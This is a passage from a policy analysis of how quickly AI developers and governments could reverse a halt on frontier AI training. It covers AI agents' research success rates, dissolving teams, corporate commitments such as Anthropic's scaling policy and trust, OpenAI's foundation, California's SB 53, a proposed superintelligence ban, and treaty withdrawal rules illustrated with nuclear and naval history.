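Funding the researchers separately, at different universities and on different subjects, would do more to slow a restart. It would also make them easier for rivals to recruit one by one.

### What AI agents change

A developer may soon need far fewer people to resume. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents did best at monitoring training runs for signs of trouble, with 79% success, and worst at writing the code that serves models to users, where Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports a 75%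 failure rate. Meta's engineers needed this kind of monitoring skill in 2021, so agents have begun to take over work that once depended on experience.

These numbers do not mean that agents could replace half of a research team. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, presumably ones that agents have some chance of completing. Research also consists of long chains of tasks. If a project needed five such tasks in a row and each succeeded independently 46% of the time, agents would finish the project unaided only about 2% of the time. A person who checks each step and repairs the failures can raise that rate a great deal, so a small experienced team with agents is much more capable than agents alone. OpenAI, as quoted by Udinmwen, maintains that "humans are still central to AI development".

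Google DeepMind's figures suggest the same. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company saw no significant speed-up in its overall progress at that time. By late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI helps a lot at many steps but people still limit the pace of the rest.

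AI agents that run experiments for researchers also usually leave logs of the instructions, code and results, including those from failed attempts. New staff or other agents could read these logs later, so some knowledge that would once have left with the team remains unless the developer deletes the logs too.

If success rates keep rising as they did between March and October, dissolving a team in 2027 will delay a restart by less than it would today. A developer that wanted the delay to last would have to keep its remaining models from doing AI research, which means controlling the chips they run on.

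### Capabilities teams and safety teams

Dissolving a safety team does nothing to slow development. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. That month OpenAI also released GPT-4o and announced it had begun training its next frontier model. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, so some of the safety expertise moved to a competitor, but OpenAI lost it while its models were improving quickly.

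A developer that wants to hold back should dissolve the teams that make models more capable, such as those for pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning, and keep the people who study and test them. But the two kinds of work overlap. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI systems from human judgements of their behaviour, and a later version of that method helped make ChatGPT useful to the public. People who can find out why a model misbehaves can often make it work better too, so a large safety team that keeps its chips could restart frontier work in months.

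Moving capabilities researchers into safety, as Anthropic did in the autumn, adds people to safety work and keeps them away from rivals, but the company can move them back in a day. Dismissing them might slow that one company for longer, but it would lose people who understand its models' faults in detail, including faults in systems that customers keep using during the halt.

The history of the nuclear laboratories suggests what can go wrong when experienced people leave during a pause. The United States stopped testing in 1958 for about three years, and some senior staff left. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that those who stayed, especially the younger ones, came to trust their computer programs too much. When testing resumed, an explosion showed that the programs had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. At Los Alamos in 1993, veterans facing a permanent test ban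 worried that someone would always be willing to certify an untested weapon. If an AI company ended a long halt with a new team, few of the people deciding whether its first new model was safe would have seen an earlier one go wrong.

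## Can a company bind itself to its own restraint?

A company can stop its managers from ending a halt only by giving someone outside management the power to refuse a restart. No leading AI developer is known to have done this for training. In February 2026, Anthropic's board dropped the company's best-known promise to pause without needing anyone else's consent. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors and the foundation that controls OpenAI could each probably bring about a halt by replacing directors, but neither has to, and either could later allow a restart.

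### Who has to agree before a promise ends

The table lists six ways a company can commit itself to restraint, roughly in order of how much agreement it needs to back out. The delays are rough estimates of how long it would take to arrange a lawful restart if everyone agreed.

| Instrument | Who must agree to end it | Who can sue over a breach | Delay if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Managers, sometimes the board | Regulators or investors, if the promise misled people | A day |
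| Board resolution | A majority of directors | Shareholders, with little chance of winning | Days |
| Charter clause with a high threshold | The board and, say, 80% of shareholder votes | Shareholders | 2 to 3 months |
| Veto share or trust | The outsider who holds it | The holder | Days to months |
| Contract | The other party | The other party | Days |
| Money forfeited on breach | Whoever would receive the money, unless the company simply pays | The same | None if it pays |

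Managers can rewrite a published policy whenever they like, unless they have agreed to ask the board. If a company breaks its policy while publicly claiming to follow it, the Federal Trade Commission can sue it for deception, and investors who relied on the claim may sue too. The company can avoid both kinds of lawsuit by changing the policy first. A board resolution is slightly harder to reverse, because it binds managers until the directors pass another.

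A company's charter is the legal document that creates it and sets out its powers. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, the directors must propose any amendment and shareholders must approve it. The charter can require more than a simple majority for an amendment, and removing that requirement takes the same larger vote. If a charter forbade training runs above a certain size, a shareholder could ask a court to stop one. The clause's strength depends on who holds the votes. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the general vote, so repealing a clause that required 80% approval to repeal would take their votes plus about three-fifths of the rest.

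A veto share lets an outsider block particular decisions without owning much of the company. In 2018 the owners of the search engine Ecosia gave one to a Swiss foundation so that nobody could sell the company or take out its profits. An AI developer could create a similar share with a veto over restarting frontier training. Since 2024, Delaware law has also let a company promise a shareholder that it won't take certain actions without that shareholder's approval.

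A contract binds a company only until the other party releases it, so the choice of partner matters. OpenAI lifted its contractual limits on Microsoft's AI work when the two renegotiated in 2025. A cloud provider or investor that profits from AI would probably release a developer just as readily, but a safety charity might refuse.

Courts have a mixed record of enforcing such contracts in time. When Elon Musk tried to back out of buying Twitter in July 2022, Twitter sued under a clause that allowed a judge to order him to complete the purchase. He completed it in October, before the case reached trial. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had a contract with its owner, Unilever, that gave an independent board authority over the brand's social mission, but in June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business against that board's wishes. The board sued within a week. In August a judge refused to intervene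 because the board had not shown irreparable harm, and the two sides settled in December. A developer that broke its contract could finish a training run of one to three months in that time.

A company can also deposit money that it will lose if it restarts training. The deposit makes a restart more expensive but doesn't block it, and it would have to be very large to matter to a frontier developer. But American courts treat a payment far above the other party's likely loss as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. A developer might get around this by putting the money in a trust that pays a charity if training resumes.

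### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and attached safeguards to each. The policy committed the company to pause scaling or delay new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with those safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes the promise as covering development as well as release. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did.

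The promise had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons to meet its third safety level, which it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's. But Anthropic left the fourth level and above largely undefined, so nobody knew exactly what would trigger a pause at the capabilities that worried people most.

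On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the stricter industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its main argument is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

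In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) added some practical reasons. The capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The federal government had also done little about AI safety. The highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". The company could have defined the upper levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. A statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost, also cited "heightened competition".

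Very few people had to agree to this change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose amendments. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The trust has no veto, shareholders don't vote, and the company only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. The 2023 version also required the board to consult the trust before approving changes.

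*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any laboratory's safety promises. Anthropic's defenders can fairly reply that it had always called the policy a living document and changed it openly. But that also means a rival that had slowed down because it relied on the promise would have had no remedy.

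Version 3.0 still contains two conditional promises to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic is about to build such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are as good. Anthropic judges whether either condition holds. The first will rarely hold while several companies are close together at the frontier, and the second fails if even one competitor at that level lacks strong safety measures.

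According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the April updates made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. It based this on the models it expected to build, and judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's 2023 promise was meant for roughly this situation, and would have required a pause if the company crossed a threshold without the matching safeguards. The company now uses its own judgement to decide whether to pause.

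On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei hopes to "formalize over time" the voluntary steps he announced that day. Until then, Anthropic can withdraw them, as it withdrew its earlier promise.

### Could Anthropic's trust order a halt?

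Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 but gave the buyers almost no control. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the business against shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the listing, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

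Two special shares carry most of the power at Anthropic. One lets the trust elect and remove four of the seven directors. The other gives a company owned by the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, which lets it elect the remaining three directors. The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

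Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop the company from doing something, but Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust has one direct veto. If Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because other companies' models already pose similar dangers, both the board and the trust must approve its risk report. But this veto is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the board could remove it after only consulting the trust.

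The trust's stronger power is to replace directors. To force a halt that the founders opposed, it would need the votes of all four of its directors. It can choose three of them freely. For the fourth, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's candidate, or its removal of a sitting director without cause, and put the question to an employee vote. If the employees sided with the founders, the trust could count on only three of the seven votes. Mowshowitz (2026) likewise concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how strongly employees may resist a board that threatens their company.

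Even a successful halt would last only as long as the trustees wanted it to. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The four in office in October were a charity executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz considers them a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier calls relying on five such people "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

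Abolishing the trust would be difficult. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026), found that under the charter in force shortly before the listing, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. The company also had to give the trust advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

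Few people can sue to enforce these commitments. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the case, which would be a stake worth tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can also sue. Under Delaware law, a shareholder with just $2 million of stock can sue directors for failing to weigh the public purpose, but directors who made an informed and disinterested decision will nearly always win. Members of the public can't sue on that ground. The arrangement therefore protects directors from angry shareholders if they choose to halt, but it does little to make them halt or to keep them from restarting.

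### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

In its 2018 charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. No outsider can enforce this promise, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies.

OpenAI accepted firmer conditions in October 2025. It began as a charity, and state attorneys general can sue to keep a charity's assets in use for its stated purpose. To turn its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, so they could demand conditions in return. In a signed agreement with California, OpenAI accepted that its charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would appoint and remove every director of the business, although the foundation owns only 26% of the shares. The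 foundation's safety committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety standards. On safety matters, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

Because California is a party to the agreement, OpenAI can't lawfully drop these terms by itself, and the attorney general can sue if it breaks them. That makes the terms stronger than Anthropic's promise to pause was. But the committee has explicit power only to halt releases, which might not extend to training a model for use inside the company. The directors of the business would probably have to order a halt to training, and the foundation could replace them if they refused.

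Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity law quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem by seating Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, only on the foundation's board. Christiano attends meetings of the business's board but has no vote there. Sam Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

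### When the law enforces a company's own policy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some voluntary promises binding. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models with over 10²⁶ operations must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. New York and the European Union have also begun to require published frameworks.

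The law holds a company to its stated policy but leaves it free to choose that policy. A developer can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law may discourage strong promises, since a company can be fined only for breaking a promise it has made. Anthropic addresses the law mainly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be enforceable under the law.

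The fines are also small. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so a $1 million fine is about eight minutes' revenue. A court case and bad publicity would hurt it more. Legislators could make published frameworks much harder to reverse by requiring notice before a company weakens one. A six-month notice period would delay a lawful restart by up to six months and warn everyone else.

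The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is weaker than SB 53 because its commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty. Amodei says it encourages the whole industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators. A company that ignored the accord might lose favour with the government, which is also a large customer. But the government could abandon the accord as easily as a company could. Admitting evaluators also does not oblige anyone to halt.

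### What binding costs

Investors may sue a company that gives up profits. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a measure that Craigslist's two controlling shareholders had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder, partly because they were protecting the site's community culture at shareholders' expense. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid most of this risk because they are public benefit corporations. A listed company can still face claims that it misled investors about how likely it was to halt development, so it would have to disclose a binding commitment clearly in its filings.

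A developer that might have to stop could also find it harder to raise money. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask what a 90-day delay would cost. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11%, which implies costs of about $15 billion a quarter. The company could pay those costs for about two years without any customers. But it has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, which it can't cover from savings. Lenders and landlords would want to know what would happen to those payments in a long halt.

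There is little evidence on how much more investors would charge. They bought Anthropic's shares eagerly despite having almost no say, and Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter finding that shares in technology companies with unequal voting rights outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. But those investors were mostly backing founders who wanted to grow quickly, and investors may respond differently to a charter that could force the company to stop growing.

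A rule that nobody can change may also turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. A year later the company decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't justify them. It had also planned tests with a safety margin of six times the current scale of training, but found it couldn't measure that margin reliably. If it had put these details in a charter that needed an 80% vote to amend, it might still be following them. A better clause would let the board tighten the rules on its own but require outsiders' consent to loosen them, and would leave the choice of tests to experts.

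### What a legal barrier can delay

If a company's charter forbids training, the company still has its chips, weights and staff, so it can begin training on the day the rule ends or the day it decides to ignore it. Cutting up a bomber is harder to reverse, because no vote or court ruling can put it back together. A legal barrier also binds only the people and companies it names, so a developer could license its methods to a new company outside the agreement. A careful contract would cover subsidiaries, successors and the sale of important assets, but not researchers who resign.

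A company can bind itself cheaply through its own governing documents, and outsiders can read the terms. Anthropic's trust agreement was secret until the company filed to go public, but now anyone can check whose consent it requires and for what. A listed company must also send its shareholders the text of a proposed charter amendment before they vote, so rivals would usually have weeks of warning before a lawful restart.

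An unlawful restart would be faster, but a frontier developer depends on other companies for electricity, rented computers, banking and insurance. If a judge ordered it to stop training, a cloud provider that knew of the order and kept supplying computers for the run could be in contempt of court. Such an order could stop training within days at a company that rents most of its chips, provided the judge acted quickly and the government wanted the order obeyed.

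## Can a nation bind itself by law or treaty?

A law can stop a company that wants to restart, but the government that passed the law can repeal it. A US president can revoke an executive order in a day. Congress can repeal a statute in about a week if it hurries, though it usually takes months or years. Most arms control treaties let a country leave on three to twelve months' notice. A legal ban doesn't remove chips, model weights or staff unless it requires their removal, so once a country has lifted the ban or left the treaty, it can restart as fast as its hardware allows.

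### Undoing an order, a statute, an amendment or a treaty

The table uses American rules. The times assume that everyone who has to agree does.

| Instrument | What must happen to undo it | Shortest realistic time |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president signs another order | A day |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress vote for repeal, which in practice takes 60 of 100 senators, and the president signs | About a week |
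| Constitutional provision | Two-thirds of both houses and 38 of the 50 states agree | 3 to 10 months |
| Treaty | The president gives notice and waits | Usually 3 to 12 months |

An executive order does little to bind a nation, because a later president can revoke it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

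Congress can act quickly in an emergency. It authorised military force within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the president signed the measure on 18 September. Without an emergency, repealing even an unpopular law takes longer. A 1988 expansion of Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, infuriated many of those it was meant to help, and Congress took 17 months to repeal it.

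A president may be able to suspend a statute without repeal by declining to enforce it. In 2024 Congress banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. On his first day back in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban, and he kept extending the reprieve for about a year while he arranged a sale. A president could suspend an AI ban in the same way, and developers might restart the banned work if they trusted the reprieve to last.

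A constitutional ban on frontier AI in the United States would be very hard to remove because 13 states could block its repeal, but the same number could prevent its adoption. The country has repealed an amendment only once, to end Prohibition, the ban on alcohol. Congress proposed that repeal in February 1933, and enough states had ratified it by early December. The fastest ratification of any amendment took 100 days, for the one that lowered the voting age in 1971.

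### Nuclear power in Austria and Sweden

Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf and never switched it on. In a referendum in November 1978, voters rejected it by fewer than 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power by ordinary statute the next month. The owners kept the finished plant in working order for more than six years, hoping politicians would change their minds. They gave up in March 1985, after a last attempt in parliament to reopen the question failed. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 hardened public opinion against nuclear power, and in 1999 parliament put the ban into constitutional law, so lifting it now takes a two-thirds majority.

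By then little was left to restart. The owners had sold parts of the plant to similar German reactors as spares, the operating crew had dispersed, and a nearby coal-fired station was using the power lines. Austria still had nuclear physicists and a small research reactor, but it had never had a workforce with years of experience running a nuclear power station. The constitutional law made the ban harder to repeal, but the ban had already lasted 21 years without it.

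In 1980, Sweden voted to give up nuclear power, when it had six reactors running and six more on the way. Parliament set 2010 as the deadline but let the utilities finish the other six. The twelve reactors soon supplied about half of the country's electricity, and replacing them looked expensive. Only two had closed by the deadline. In June 2010, parliament voted 174 to 172 to let utilities replace old reactors with new ones.

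From 1987 to 2006, Swedish law forbade anyone to draw up designs or cost estimates for a new reactor in the country, a rule critics called the "thought ban". Sweden kept the skill of running reactors because its existing ones stayed in operation, but it largely lost the skill of building them. The Swedish firm that built nine of the country's twelve reactors finished its last in 1985 and later came under foreign ownership. In 2025 the state-owned utility Vattenfall narrowed its choice of suppliers for new reactors to one American and one British company. The first new reactor is unlikely to open before the mid-2030s, about 25 years after the vote to allow it, although low electricity prices and doubts about financing caused much of that delay.

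Austria's ban lasted mainly because it came before anyone depended on the plant. A ban on frontier AI would be more like Sweden's, because companies already earn billions from frontier models and customers have built them into their work. If a law let existing models keep running, as Sweden did with its reactors, the industry would keep its skills and many people would still have a reason to seek repeal.

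### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. They presented it as a way to enforce promises that companies had broken. Sanders's office noted in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if it outran their safeguards.

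The bill has a permanent part and a temporary one. The permanent part would forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms human thinking in most areas or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out an attack that destroys humanity or strips it of power. The ban would also cover any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

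The temporary part would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That is a fiftieth of the computation used to train Grok 4, and 100,000 H100s running at 30% of their top speed would reach it in about four days. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then need to get a charter from the department, submit plans before building a model, and get approval before releasing it.

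The ban probably covers models that already exist. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" a system with even one precursor trait, and that the first listed trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill's sponsors have said that today's models can automate research. If they are right, a company would break the law just by storing the weights of one. However, Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes the bill, and a court might read the trait more narrowly.

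The bill is much milder on hardware. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes no plan to seize or scrap chips, so a company that obeyed the law could keep its data centres and use them for permitted work. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, and the government would use export controls to hinder development abroad. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

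A later Congress could repeal the act like any other statute. If developers had deleted their best models but kept their chips, code, data and staff, they could then train replacements in two to three months. The pause would be even easier to end, because that wouldn't require a vote in Congress. A president could end it by quickly filling the department with people who would write lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

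The act is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress soon, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract some Republicans. The full bill uses that term only once, according to *Reason*, and never defines it, so a narrower bill would need a definition that a prosecutor could use.

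Another of Sanders's proposals might cause a longer delay after it ends. The bill he introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Companies could resume construction the day after the ban ended, but they would have lost the building time, and each large site takes a year or more to build. The bill would not affect data centres already in operation.

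### How countries leave treaties

A country that bans frontier AI on its own risks losing its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

The general rules for leaving treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Three of its articles matter most here:

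- **Article 54** lets a country leave in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent.
- **Article 56** covers treaties with no exit clause. A country can't leave one unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. If there is such a right, the country must give at least twelve months' notice.
- **Article 62** lets a country leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties had not foreseen the change, the old circumstances were an essential reason for their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

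Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, thinks the most likely way for an AI treaty to meet the conditions of Article 62 is for a country outside the treaty to gain a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members. But the negotiators would almost certainly have foreseen this, so the article would not apply. Courts also interpret the article strictly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use it to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams, although communism had collapsed in both countries since they signed.

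Most arms control treaties avoid this problem with an exit clause. A typical one lets a country withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The country must give notice, usually with its reasons, but it judges for itself whether the events qualify.

Finke surveyed nine agreements on weapons and the environment to see how they end.

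| Agreement | Notice period | Who has used it to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea, though many states dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | 1 year | Nobody |
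| START (1991) | 6 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | 1 year | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 1 year | Nobody |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X sets three.)

None of these agreements specifies conditions for ending it entirely once its goal is met. START had a 15-year time limit, but that limit did not depend on whether the danger had passed. The exit clauses mostly cover countries that want to leave before the treaty's goal is met.

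Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an AI treaty that limits training compute. Suppose a country outside the treaty has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Finke argues that members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest data centre so far took about four months to build, so with a longer notice period, members could still be bound by the treaty when the outsider overtook them. Finke places four months at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010, so most of those agreements require longer notice.

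Finke's calculation is about protecting a country that wants to leave, but the countries that stay need time too. Suppose a member with 325,000 H100s gives notice, waits the full four months, and then starts a run the size of Grok 4's. At 30% of the chips' top speed, the run takes about two months, so the other members have about six months to respond. They have less if the departing country uses the four months to prepare its code and data, which a compute limit would not prevent. A longer notice period would give them more time but make it harder for all members to react to a challenger outside the treaty. If members could reliably track chips in countries outside the treaty, they would see a challenger coming sooner and could accept a longer notice period.

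In the United States, joining a treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have left treaties without asking it. Congress can restrict the president's power to withdraw, as it did in 2023 when it passed a law forbidding the president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar law for an AI treaty would make a lawful exit harder, although a president might challenge it in court.

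### What warning did the notice give?

North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, a day before the three-month notice period ended. On 10 January 2003 it revived the announcement and claimed that it had only one day left to wait. Many governments reject this claim, and the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal.

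North Korea had begun the forbidden work well before it gave one day's notice of withdrawal in 2003. In 1992 inspectors had found signs that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted, and it had expelled the inspectors monitoring its reactor before it gave notice. Other countries therefore learned far more from inspections and intelligence than from the notice. After the notice, they still had more than three and a half years before North Korea's first bomb test.

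The United States followed the rules much more closely when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which barred it and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. President Bush gave six months' notice on 13 December 2001, arguing that the treaty kept the country from protecting itself against terrorists and hostile states. Construction of interceptor silos officially began at Fort Greely, Alaska, two days after the treaty lapsed in June 2002. The first interceptor went into its silo in July 2004.

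American preparations began well before the notice. The Pentagon had been testing interceptors since 1999 at sites the treaty permitted, and in August 2001 contractors started clearing land at Fort Greely, which the administration argued was legal. In October the administration postponed some radar tests that might have broken the treaty. Russia had plenty of warning, since Bush had campaigned on missile defence, and the first interceptor was not in place until two years after the treaty ended. Russia responded by declaring that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty on nuclear warheads that had never come into force.

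Japan had even longer to prepare when it left the Washington Naval Treaty. It gave two years' notice in December 1934, and its navy spent those years designing the battleship *Yamato*, which it began building in 1937. The United States used the same two years to design its own new battleships.

In all three cases, most of the delay came from building reactors, silos and shipyards, and the formal notice period added at most two years. A country that left an AI treaty with its data centres intact would have no comparable construction to do. Its rivals would get little more warning than the notice period, and none if the country had already begun training in secret.

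### The exit clause in the MIRI draft

People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have tried to close this gap. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has chip rules much like those in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The treaty would last indefinitely and allow withdrawal for "extraordinary events" on 12 months' notice. During those months, the departing country would have to show that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. It would either hand over its chip-making equipment and every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to a custodian approved by the treaty's agency, or make them permanently unusable.

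A country that complied would leave the treaty with almost no ability to restart. It would have to buy or build new chips while other members refused to sell to it, which could take many years. None of the treaties in Finke's survey requires anything like this. But a country that leaves because it wants to build advanced AI needs its chips, so it would probably refuse to comply. For such cases, the draft allows members to use sabotage, seizure or military force against a former member if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. This threat might deter a small country, but it would be much less credible against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons.

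Loosening the treaty's limits on training would be far easier than leaving the treaty. Amending the main text requires every member's agreement, but the agency's technical staff can propose a higher training limit, and its 15-member Executive Council can approve it by a majority of those voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. This lets the agency correct a badly chosen limit quickly, but it also gives a country that wants to resume training an alternative to withdrawal. A much higher limit might count as a change to the treaty's purpose, which would need every member's consent, but the draft doesn't specify how much higher it would have to be.

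### When the rule may be wrong

A permanent rule can outlast the danger it was meant to address. Finke points out that an AI treaty with no end condition may continue after researchers have solved the safety problems, and that some groups may work to keep it in force. A permanent rule can also become too weak. A limit on training compute restricts less every year as methods improve, so a limit that nobody can change may end up permitting what it was meant to prevent.

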